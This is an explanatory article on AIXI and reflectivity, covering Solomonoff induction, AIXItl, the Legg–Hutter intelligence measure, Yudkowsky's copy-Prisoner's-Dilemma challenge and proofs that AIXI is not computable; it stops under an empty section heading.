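# Reflectivity and AIXI: is self-modelling a separate kind of intelligence, and how could it be defined?

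## What are AIXI and reflectivity, and what is the claim?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000. It combines prediction that covers every computable world with planning over the agent's whole life. It assumes unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. Theorists use it roughly as physicists use idealized objects, and Yudkowsky (2015) calls it the "perfect rolling sphere" of the theory of advanced agents.

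Reflectivity is the ability to represent and reason about oneself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that people have this ability but AIXI does not, and that AIXI therefore loses reward on some tasks that people can handle. Defenders of AIXI agree that it has no representation of itself but dispute the consequences. Much of the disagreement comes from small details of AIXI's definition.

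### Agent, environment, reward and policy

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts from two systems that take turns, an agent and an environment. In each cycle the agent sends out an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that turns any history into the next action, and the agent's goal is to maximize its total reward. The environment is also a rule, deterministic or probabilistic, that turns the history and the latest action into the next percept.

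Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the scheme with a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the settled coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the rounds, while either of the other guesses wins a quarter. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. To Legg and Hutter, any game, problem or test seems to fit this scheme, and it is hard to think of an everyday task that does not.

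Hutter models both agent and environment as Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The two machines share one tape for actions and another for percepts, and each calculates on its own work tape, which the other cannot read. AIXI is therefore a Cartesian agent (after Descartes, who separated mind from matter). It stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs, and nothing that happens in the environment can change how it chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him.

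The opposite case is an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. People and robots are embedded agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and may encounter other things in it that are very similar to her.

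### Solomonoff induction

An agent that knew its environment exactly would only need to plan. AIXI starts out ignorant and has to predict, and for this it uses Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. Take a universal Turing machine U, a machine that can run any program. The probability of a string of symbols x is then

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

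Here p runs over the programs whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The factor 2^(-ℓ(p)) is the chance that ℓ(p) tosses of a fair coin spell out p, so ξ(x) is the chance that U's output begins with x when its input is random. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, which gives a numerical version of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

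Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test question that asks which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers for k from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. If the program for the polynomial were 20 bits longer than the program for the even numbers (an invented figure), Solomonoff's method would give it about a millionth of the weight of the shorter program.

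The predicted probability of a next symbol is the probability of the history with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the history alone. Programs whose output contradicts the history drop out of both sums. Hutter bounds the predictor's total squared error on a computable sequence, where the squared error at each step is the square of 1 minus the probability it gave to the symbol that actually came. If the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, the total over the whole infinite sequence is at most ½ ln 2 · K. For a 100-bit program this is less than 35, so the predictor must become nearly certain of the correct symbol at nearly every step. Another choice of U changes program lengths only by a constant, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes, and so adds only a constant number of errors on such sequences.

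The guarantee holds only if the source of the data is computable. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of possible environments to which it gives non-zero probability. AIXI is not computable, so it falls outside its own hypothesis class.

### The AIXI rule

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

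Here k is the present cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The letters a, o and r are the action, observation and reward in the cycle given by their subscript. Each q is a program representing one candidate environment. The universal machine U runs q on a list of actions and outputs a list of percepts.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights 2^(-ℓ(q)) of all the environments that would return exactly these percepts in response to exactly these actions. The list includes the real past up to cycle k and one imagined future after it. The square bracket holds the total reward in that imagined future. Further left, each Σ adds up over the percepts that might come next, and each max selects the best action at a later cycle. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose again. Finally, arg max returns the present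 action with the highest total. (The weights do not add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same number would not change which action comes out on top.)

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose that AIXI runs for two cycles and considers only two environments. Environment A has a weight of 1/4, as a two-bit program would, and environment B has a weight of 1/8, as a three-bit program would. In the first cycle, AIXI's action has no effect, the reward is zero, and a lamp either lights or stays dark. In this example, it lights. In the second cycle, AIXI presses a left or a right button. The left button gives a reward of 1 in environment A and 0 in B, and the right button does the reverse.

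| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Chance that the lamp lights | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Weight after the lamp lights | 1/16 | 3/32 |
| Share of the total | 40% | 60% |

Before the lamp lit, environment A had two thirds of the total weight, so the expected reward was 2/3 for the left button and 1/3 for the right. Afterwards it is 0.4 for the left and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button. The size of the rewards also matters. If the left button gave a reward of 2 in environment A, its expected reward would be 0.8, and AIXI would press it even though B is now the likelier environment.

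The programs in Hutter's formula are all deterministic, so an environment where the lamp lights with some probability represents a set of them. If the lamp had been certain to stay dark in A, seeing it light would have reduced A's weight to zero. Hutter describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of programs that the history has contradicted. The full agent does the same calculation over infinitely many programs and every possible continuation.

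The environments in AIXI's formula take actions as inputs and do not generate them, so no term predicts what AIXI will do. Instead, the max operators select the best action at each later step. As Yudkowsky describes it, AIXI maximises on the assumption that its future selves will keep updating and maximising in the same way. This is a kind of assumption about itself, which AIXI can never revise from experience.

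Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He proves a weaker result, that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He also states that AIXI is universally optimal, but labels this a claim that he expects to hold, and he reports that no universal agent can approach the best achievable average reward in all environments. Yudkowsky says that AIXI could, to a first approximation, solve every ordinary problem that any human or civilisation could solve, so the dispute is about problems that are not ordinary.

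### AIXItl, the computable version

No computer can carry out the AIXI rule exactly, though a program that runs forever can approximate it more and more closely. Hutter therefore defined AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs at most l bits long that run for at most t steps per cycle. These programs are policies, or candidate ways of acting, whereas the programs q in the AIXI rule are candidate environments. Short summaries, including Yudkowsky's, tend to describe l and t as limits on hypotheses about the world.

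Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to earn. A bad program could output a huge estimate, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs proven never to overstate their expected reward. In each cycle, it then runs every remaining program on the history so far, takes the action of the program with the highest estimate, and receives the next percept.

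Hutter proves that this agent is at least as intelligent, by an ordering he defines, as any program within the limits that has such a proof. Its run time is of the order of 2^l · t per cycle, in addition to an enormous one-off proof search. With l at 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30, so AIXItl runs vastly longer per cycle than any program it evaluates. Hutter also concedes that AIXItl will not select a program that acts well but cannot justify a high estimate in reasonable time.

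Critics focus on his comparison of AIXItl with people. He writes that AIXItl is inferior to human thinking only in the computing time it needs, not in the quality of its outputs. He adds that if some Turing machine outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, though it may take longer by a very large constant factor. A fair task on which a person beats AIXItl, even when computing time is ignored, would be an argument against his claim.

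### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version gives each policy π a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. V is the expected total reward of policy π in μ. The score is an average of expected reward in which simpler environments count for more. How much more depends on the reference machine, the universal machine that runs the programs.

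AIXI gets the highest score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought which reward after each observation, since many simple environments have some regularity that such a table will record.

Legg and Hutter do not restrict how an agent works internally. A self-model, meaning whatever in an agent represents its own behaviour, reasoning or physical make-up, can raise the agent's score only by increasing its reward. An environment in E computes each percept from the actions the agent has actually taken, without access to the rule that chose them. If self-knowledge helps in some worlds because something there reads, copies or predicts the agent itself, it is not obvious that this sum properly accounts for those worlds.

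### Four senses of reflectivity

In his 2012 survey, Hutter describes self-awareness as the capacity to reason about one's own thoughts. He suggests that this might technically require only that an agent have and use a model of itself, including aspects of its own algorithm. He asks whether AIXI is self-aware in this sense but leaves the question open. Writers on the subject have meant at least four different things by this capacity.

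The simplest form of reflectivity is predicting one's own behaviour. A man who gives his car keys to a friend before a party predicts that he might later try to drive drunk. AIXI has only the built-in assumption that it will maximise expected reward. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses a variant called Self-AIXI, which has one weighted mixture over environments and another over policies, and learns about its own policy. The paper suggests that human planning is arguably similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

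An agent may also be able to locate itself as a physical part of the world. A robot has this ability if its map of the room includes the box that houses its processor, and if it can work out how damage to the box would affect its later choices. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXItl lacks this ability. Someone could use rewards to train it to produce the motor outputs of self-improvement, but it would model only which outputs lead people to reward it, and not that the change would alter its own future actions.

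Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences, and ask whether the first should act as though its decision controlled both robots. Recognising that a copy's choice will match one's own takes more than predicting oneself. An agent could forecast its own actions well from past statistics and still treat an identical machine as unrelated to itself.

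The last sense is reasoning about one's own reasoning, and about the successors one might build or become. Yudkowsky (2004), in a mailing-list message headed *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, discusses the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. He argues that before replacing the part that checks its proofs, the machine appears to need a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, thought this requirement was too strong, and that it might be enough to prove that whatever the new checker accepts is either true or something the old one would have accepted. Either way, the machine has to reason about the soundness of a reasoner, which is different from knowing where its processor is or what it will do tomorrow.

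### The claim in testable form

The claim that AIXI lacks a kind of intelligence can lead to an argument about words unless it is stated in a form that a task could confirm or refute. One such form is that, on some tasks scored by reward alone, a weaker agent with a self-model beats a stronger predictor and planner without one. "Weaker" and "stronger" must be measured independently of the task in question, and the Legg–Hutter score is the obvious candidate for this.

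"Scored by reward alone" means that the agent with the self-model has to earn more reward. It gets no credit for describing its inner life or for being conscious. Hutter calls the question of consciousness philosophically interesting but practically unimportant.

Even so, the statement is too easy to satisfy as it stands, because weaker agents often beat stronger ones by luck. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty banknotes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins a note by saying "Yes", so any sensible player soon says "Yes" every time, unaware that a "Yes" in the thirteenth round will get him shot. A very dim player who has missed the pattern and happens to say "No" in that round survives, but this does not make missing the pattern a kind of intelligence. An environment that rewards every agent except AIXI would satisfy the statement just as easily.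 The weaker agent's advantage should therefore have to come from its self-model, so that removing the self-model and changing nothing else removes the advantage. The task should also resemble situations that agents actually meet.

Suppose that some task passes all these tests. There are still four ways to read the result.

- Reflectivity is a separate ability, which no amount of skill in predicting and planning for an outside world can replace.
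- AIXI has a gap in its hypothesis class: as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, an environment that itself runs AIXI is not among those that AIXI considers, so proofs that assume the true environment is in the class do not apply.
- The difference lies in decision theory, the study of how a choice should depend on its expected results, because AIXI counts only what its action causes, while other rules also count what the action is evidence of, as does a variant that Wyeth and Hutter analyse.
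- The failure is an artefact of idealisation, which comes from setting an agent with unlimited computing power against a computable world, and the part of it that would carry over to real machines binds people as well.

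## What task did Yudkowsky say people can solve and AIXI cannot?

The task is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2003 on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, in an exchange with Ben Goertzel and with Shane Legg, later Hutter's co-author on *Universal Intelligence*. Goertzel, discussing his AI project Novamente, leaned towards teaching such a system morality through experience, reinforcing good behaviour with feedback, and expected the theory to mature along the way. Yudkowsky thought that this method could go badly wrong while appearing to work. He used AIXI as a test case because its definition is complete, so nobody can answer an objection by promising to add a feature later.

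Yudkowsky told Goertzel that people easily solve some physically realisable problems that AIXI, as far as he could tell, cannot solve even in principle. Goertzel replied that he did not see this or believe it, but that he had not thought very hard about AIXI and had no time to do so that week. His doubt was natural given what Hutter had claimed for AIXItl, a claim that people on the list repeated in looser terms. One writer in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of messages, says that AIXItl will provably match any other program of bounded length, apart from constant factors.

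Yudkowsky attributed AIXI's failure to its decision process, which he said could not handle "Golden correlations". He wrote that he had seen this at once when he read Hutter's definition. He did not define the term there, and said he had explained it to only two other people. Judging by the game he chose as his example, he seems to have meant correlations between an agent's decision and events that the decision does not cause.

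### The conditions, and why Gödel sentences would not do

Yudkowsky promised Legg a challenge that was intuitively fair and physically realisable, with important counterparts in the real world. Reward alone would determine who had done better. Solving it would also require a kind of rational reasoning that AIXItl cannot carry out.

Nobody can build AIXI, so a challenge that could physically be carried out has to use AIXItl. A fair comparison is with a person whose mind runs as a program within the same limits l and t. The challenge counts only reward, which leaves aside the separate complaint that AIXI would be dangerous. The condition about reasoning rules out success by luck, so the dim player who survives the banknote game by missing the pattern would not count.

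That condition also excludes a different way for AIXItl to lose. *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a LessWrong post, describes a game in which the player sees a random-looking string of 512 bits and presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1. The player then sees a second string, from which a standard scrambling function produces the first. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse that function, so the player has no practical way to predict the second string from the first. Button 1 always pays a dollar. A person soon learns to ignore the strings and press 1 every time, but the post argues that AIXItl never does. If the argument is right, people beat AIXItl at an easy game that contains no copy of the player, and a self-model would not help AIXItl win.

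Legg guessed that Yudkowsky had a mathematical quiz in mind. An examiner would show AIXI a series of statements, some resembling Gödel sentences, and reward it for saying correctly whether each was true. A Gödel sentence for a formal system amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". Kurt Gödel showed how to construct one for any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic. The sentence is true, but the system cannot prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that people can see that such sentences are true and machines cannot. Legg suspected that his guess was too close to Penrose's argument.

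Yudkowsky rejected recognising true Gödel sentences as such a task because Gödel's theorem is conditional. A mathematician knows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional itself. People believe the usual systems are consistent because nobody has yet found a contradiction in them. This is induction, which AIXItl can also do. After losing reward over a few Gödel sentences, AIXItl would adopt a more complicated rule that classified them correctly. In the long run it would learn whatever rule the examiner used, provided the rule ran within AIXItl's limits.

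Yudkowsky expected people to do worse at the quiz. Someone who has earned a reward for calling twenty such sentences true will probably call the next one true as well, even if it is about him. An invented example is "Tom will not call this sentence true". If Tom calls it true, he makes it false. If he does not, it is true, and everyone except Tom can correctly call it true. This kind of self-reference causes the same problem for people and machines, so Yudkowsky needed a game in which self-knowledge would help.

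### The game against a copy

Yudkowsky set out the game in a message headed "Breaking AIXI-tl". The Prisoner's Dilemma itself is older. Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983) credits Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation with discovering it in 1950, and Albert Tucker with naming it. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. With one common set of payoffs, a player's reward is as follows.

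| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose first that the two moves are independent, and that the other player cooperates with probability p. Cooperating earns 3p on average, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more, whatever p is. Game theorists say that defection dominates. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

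An exact copy in the same situation is not independent. Let q be the probability that its move matches one's own. Cooperating earns 3 when the moves match and 0 when they do not, so its expected reward is 3q. Defecting earns 1 when they match and 5 when they do not, so its expected reward is q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperation is better when

$$3q>5-4q,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\tfrac{5}{7}\approx 0.71.$$

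With a perfect copy, q is 1, so cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 1. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Yudkowsky's later essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* sets the reward for mutual defection at 2, so q has to exceed 5/6.

A person in this game can reason that the copy is thinking the same thoughts and will reach the same conclusion, so either both get 3 or both get 1. Yudkowsky says AIXItl cannot reason this way because it cannot simulate its twin, which runs far longer than any program AIXItl considers, and it has no abstract way to represent "a copy of myself".

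Yudkowsky specified that the human player should be selfish. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the usual story of two arrested criminals misleads people, because most of us care what happens to a partner and do not really want to betray one. Someone who cooperates out of affection for his copy is playing for different payoffs from those in the table, so his success would be evidence of sympathy rather than reflectivity.

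Nobody has ever played this game, because nobody has met an exact copy of themselves. The claim that people can solve it rests on an argument that people find convincing. Many would still defect, because the copy's move is already beyond their control. The defensible claim is therefore that a person can find and follow the reasoning for cooperation, and that AIXItl cannot.

AIXI's behaviour in a single game depends on its starting weights. Suppose it considers only four programs for the opponent, with equal weights. One copies AIXI's move, another does the opposite, a third always cooperates and the last always defects. Cooperating earns 3, 0, 3 and 0 against them, which averages 1.5. Defecting earns 1, 5, 5 and 1, which averages 3. AIXI therefore defects, its twin does the same calculation and also defects, and each gets 1. If the other three programs remain equally weighted, the copying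 program needs more than 4/7 of the total weight for cooperation to be better. At exactly 4/7, the chance of matching moves is 5/7, which agrees with the formula.

### The mirror remark and the mirror AIXI can learn

In the same message, Yudkowsky joked that AIXI and AIXItl can do anything except recognise themselves in a mirror. The remark became a saying on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, and readers looking for his argument traced it to the 2003 message. Paul Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* repeats it as one of two common complaints about physical approximations of AIXI. The other is that such a machine might take itself apart for spare parts. Christiano considered both failures mild compared with others he expected.

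Taken literally, the remark is doubtful. A robot that raises an arm in front of a mirror sees an arm go up, and AIXI is good at learning such regular connections between actions and percepts. Hutter seems to agree. A commenter under the dialogue from LessWrong Wiki, who had discussed a related problem with him, reported his view that an agent will form a self-model by watching its own actions through its camera, much as people see their own hand when they write. Other readers suggested fitting two AIXI agents with cameras, letting them move about in front of mirrors with a light that comes on whenever they receive reward, and then putting them in a room together.

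The same reply works well for the mirror that Yudkowsky had in mind. Suppose two identical AIXI agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma many times, and each sees only the other's moves and its own rewards. They start with the same weights and an empty history, so they make the same first move. They then receive the same percept, so they make the same second move, and so on. In every round, each agent sees its opponent make the same move as itself.

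AIXI has a hypothesis that fits this perfectly. In its formula, an environment receives the action before it returns the percept, so a very short program can return the agent's move as the opponent's. That program is wrong about how the world works, because the opponent isn't copying the agent's move, but its predictions are right in every round. It implies that cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1, so an AIXI that gave it most of the weight would cooperate.

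Can AIXI get to that point if both agents begin by defecting? After a run of mutual defection, the copying program fits the record, but so does a program that always defects. Suppose that these two are the only candidates left and that the copying program has weight m, out of a total of 1. With one round to go, cooperating earns 3m on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is worth trying only if m is more than 1/3. With n rounds to go, the stakes are larger, because a single attempt will show which program is right. An agent that keeps defecting collects n. If it tries cooperating once, it collects 3n if the opponent copies it, and n − 1 if the opponent always defects. The attempt is worthwhile when

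$$3nm+(n-1)(1-m)>n,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m>\frac{1}{2n+1}.$$

With 100 rounds left, half of one per cent is enough to justify the attempt. Both twins calculate the same numbers, so they both make the attempt in the same round and see it succeed. That round rules out an opponent who always defects. It also rules out tit for tat, the strategy of repeating the other player's previous move, because a tit-for-tat player would have defected once more.

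After a long run of cooperation, AIXI might consider whether its opponent would cooperate regardless, in which case defecting would earn 5 points. If it defects to find out, its twin defects in the same round and both get 1. Each loses 2 points and learns that its opponent does not cooperate regardless. Ordinary players also have a reason to defect in the last round of a series, since defecting then can't harm future cooperation. An agent that believes its opponent copies it doesn't have this problem, because it expects the opponent to match its move in the last round too.

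Yudkowsky conceded in his 2003 message that on simple problems AIXItl might happen to find false hypotheses that imply cooperation, and that later evidence would not refute them. If only reward matters, a false belief is no worse than a true one that leads to the same reward.

The reply is still not a proof, because the real AIXI considers infinitely many programs and its record of past moves constrains only some of its beliefs. The copying program agrees with the real twin in every round the agents actually play, so Hutter's error bound applies to those rounds. But no such bound applies to the moves that AIXI considers but rejects. An agent that always defects may predict its twin perfectly and never learn what would have happened if it had cooperated.

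Whether AIXI makes the discovery depends on its starting weights, and therefore on the choice of universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that some choices are disastrous. For any computable policy, there is a universal machine that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some tiny amount. The machine gives most of the weight to worlds in which any departure from the policy brings no further reward. "Always defect" is a computable policy that earns 1 per round, so twins with such a machine would defect for ever. A person equally convinced that cooperation leads to ruin would do the same, so this hardly shows that people have an ability that AIXI lacks. It does mean that AIXI is not guaranteed to cooperate in general.

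### What repeated play does not settle

Learning the copy's behaviour takes some rounds, whereas a person who knows about the copy can cooperate from the start. The difference is small in a long series. If the twins defected ten times before they tried cooperating, each would lose 20 points, less than one per cent of the 3,000 available in a thousand rounds.

If the game is played only once, the difference determines the whole reward, but it is harder to judge whether the comparison is fair. The person has decades of experience and has been told that the opponent is a copy, so AIXI should be allowed a comparable past. If AIXI had played other games against copies of itself, it would already give a high weight to the rule that this opponent makes the same move it does, and it might well cooperate in its first Prisoner's Dilemma. The hard case is an AIXI that has wide experience of the world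 but has never encountered a copy of itself.

Such an agent could also receive the news, as a string of words in its observations. It could even have seen many pairs of identical machines and learned that two machines of the same make do the same thing in the same situation. But it cannot easily apply this to itself. In the dialogue from LessWrong Wiki, the critic of AIXI says that he thinks of himself as one mind among many, so when he learns about other brains, he also learns something about his own. An AIXI agent can learn a great deal about its twin, but each of its hypotheses takes its own actions as inputs from outside, and a hypothesis that describes the twin as a physical system does not connect the twin's circuits to those inputs. Only a hypothesis that adds a direct link, like the copying program, does that. An AIXI agent with this kind of past has seen nothing that singles out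 the extra link, whereas a person infers the connection from the single fact that the opponent is a copy.

Joint plans make the same difficulty worse. Suppose that two copies have to carry a table through a door, with one leading and the other following. They stand at different ends and see different things, so each should assume "it does what I would do at the other end" rather than "it does what I do". A person can ask himself what he would do there, perhaps decide that whoever is nearer the door should lead, and expect his copy to think of the same convention. AIXI has no model of its own policy to consult. It could learn from carrying earlier tables how the agent at the far end tends to behave, or even that the agent does what AIXI itself last did at that end. That would help a lot with familiar jobs, but much less with a new one. The least supported part of Yudkowsky's claim, and probably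 the most interesting, is his expectation that on some complicated cooperative problems AIXItl would settle into a worse arrangement than people would reach. He said that he had not proved this.

### Representing the copy and treating a choice as evidence

In the game with a copy, the player has to represent the opponent as a copy and treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. The game tests both at once, though a player can do either without the other.

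A player may know that the opponent is an exact copy of him, but count only what his own move will cause. The copy is in another room, where nothing he does can affect its decision, and he gains by defecting whatever it does. He therefore defects, as does his copy, and he gets 1 even though he has a self-model and understands the situation completely.

Another player has never heard of copies, but he has read statistics showing that opponents in this tournament match the player's move 80% of the time. He treats his own choice as evidence about his opponent's move, as he would any other fact. Cooperating then earns 2.4 on average and defecting earns 1.8, so he cooperates. All he needs to know about himself is that the statistics apply to him.

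In both cases, the way the player counts evidence determines its move, and the self-model makes no difference. This gives some support to the view that the dispute is about decision theory. AIXI is like the first player in that the weight of a program in its formula depends on the past and never on the action under consideration, so planning to cooperate cannot make a cooperative opponent more likely. In repeated play, the copying program avoids this problem by modelling the connection as causal.

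A self-model is still useful because a player needs some way to estimate q. The player in the tournament got q from a table of past results. A player who can recognise a copy of itself knows without a table that q is close to 1, even if the two have never met. Yudkowsky's case is therefore strongest for a first meeting between players who already agree that their choices count as evidence, where one has a self-model and the other has only statistics about strangers.

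A crude kind of recognition takes very little intelligence. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a single game between programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program get 3 points each. With the comparison deleted and only the instruction to defect left, they get 1 point each, so the advantage comes from the self-model. But the program can do nothing else, and it will defect against a twin whose code differs by one space.

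That weakness matters for the condition about real-world counterparts, because people deal with others who think like them but never with exact copies. Barasz and colleagues overcame it with programs that look for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do. These can cooperate with programs whose code is different, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Their success depends on reasoning about another reasoner, not just recognising a copy of themselves. Games like these may not be a fair way to judge a mind, and some readers of Yudkowsky's argument complained that he had picked them to suit his conclusion.

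Commenters under the LessWrong essay *Solomonoff Cartesianism* discussed how an agent might join the two abilities. One of them began with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anyone who knows the theorem can predict that no computer anywhere will find a solution by searching for one. The commenter argued that a decision is the same kind of fact, namely what a certain procedure outputs for a certain input. An agent should therefore ask what would follow if its procedure gave a particular output, and count the consequences everywhere the procedure runs, including the move made by a copy of the agent in another room.

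According to the reply, this might handle part of the problem, but an agent would still need a way to find the processes in its model of the world that run the same computation as itself. The commenter's proposal did not provide one. This difficulty does not arise in the game against a copy, because the player knows from the rules who the opponent is.

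## Why can AIXI not contain a model of itself, and can that be repaired?

When AIXI plays against its twin, none of its hypotheses describes the twin correctly, because every hypothesis is a computer program and no computer program can do what AIXI does. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a repair that gives the programs access to an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including those that use the same device. The repaired agent's hypotheses include agents like itself, but it still defects against a known copy in a single game.

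### The diagonal argument

A predictor reads a sequence of bits and gives a probability for the next one. For any predictor, one can describe an environment that defeats it. At each step, the environment runs the predictor on the bits so far and outputs the bit with the lower probability, or 0 if both have a probability of 1/2.

The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its squared error is at least 1/4 at every step, and its total is at least 35 after 140 steps. Under Hutter's bound, Solomonoff induction's total squared error is less than 35 over an entire infinite sequence that a 100-bit program produces. A longer program would raise this limit, but the predictor's total would still eventually exceed it, because the total grows by at least 1/4 at every step.

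A predictor "masters" a class of sequences if its total error on each of them is finite. The class then cannot contain the environment that always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts. If the predictor is computable, so is this environment, and its program is only slightly longer. So no computable predictor masters every computable sequence. Solomonoff induction does, so it is not computable, and the environment that does the opposite of its predictions lies outside its hypothesis class.

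Extra computing power does not help by itself. A predictor that uses Solomonoff induction must determine whether a hypothesis will produce another bit or run forever without producing one. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will stop, would make this possible. But a world that contains this predictor also contains a halting oracle, and the oracle works only for programs that do not use one. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) objects that such a predictor must be more powerful than the environments it models, whereas a real agent cannot be more powerful than the environment it is part of.

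*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a version of the argument that uses rewards instead of forecasts. If AIXI were computable, someone could write an environment that runs its own copy of AIXI and compares the agent's actions with the copy's. The environment would give no reward while the actions match, and the maximum reward at every step after they first differ.

AIXI does what AIXI would do, so it earns no reward. It learns to predict this, and the value it expects from carrying on falls towards zero. Because the environment is computable, it has some fixed weight among AIXI's hypotheses, say one in a million, and the history never contradicts it. The expected value of doing something else is therefore always at least a millionth of the maximum. Eventually the expected value of carrying on falls below this, and AIXI, which maximises expected value, does something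 else. But then AIXI has done what AIXI would not do, which is a contradiction.

So AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine one chooses. The proof also rules out a computable environment that rewards every agent except AIXI, which would be an unfair test of intelligence. For any computable agent, though, there is a computable environment that rewards every agent except that one.

Leike and Hutter let AIXI's hypothesis class include environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and AIXI's weighted mixture of all its hypotheses is one of these. AIXI can therefore consider a world whose percepts follow the probabilities it assigns them, but it has no hypothesis for a world in which another player chooses as AIXI would.

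### How closely a program can approximate AIXI

For some problems that no program can solve outright, a program can still make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Mathematicians call these problems limit computable. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever stops by answering "no", running the other program, and changing its answer to "yes" if that program stops. The answer changes at most once, but while it is still "no", nobody can be sure it is final. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research.

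They show that AIXI does not meet this standard, for two reasons. One is that actions can tie in value. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.6. A program might estimate them at 0.58 and 0.57, then at 0.590 and 0.593, then at 0.599 and 0.598, and change its recommendation each time. Either action would do, but the program can't establish that the values are equal, so its choice may never settle.

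The other reason concerns agents with an infinite future. Hutter's original definition for this case counts rewards only in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while the other gives a tiny reward and lets the world continue without further reward. An agent that follows the original definition chooses the tiny reward. To apply the definition, a program would have to judge which futures go on for ever, and this is harder than judging whether a program stops.

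Both problems can be fixed. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best need not detect exact ties. If the definition also counts every reward the agent receives, whether or not the world later ends, there is a limit-computable agent within ε of optimal, even with an infinite future.

This near-optimal agent does not give AIXI a model of itself, although it could in principle guide research. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, any agent within 1/9 of optimal solves problems that no ordinary program can. Every hypothesis in AIXI's class must be an ordinary program, and a series of guesses with no known end is not one.

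### AIXItl is too large for its own limits

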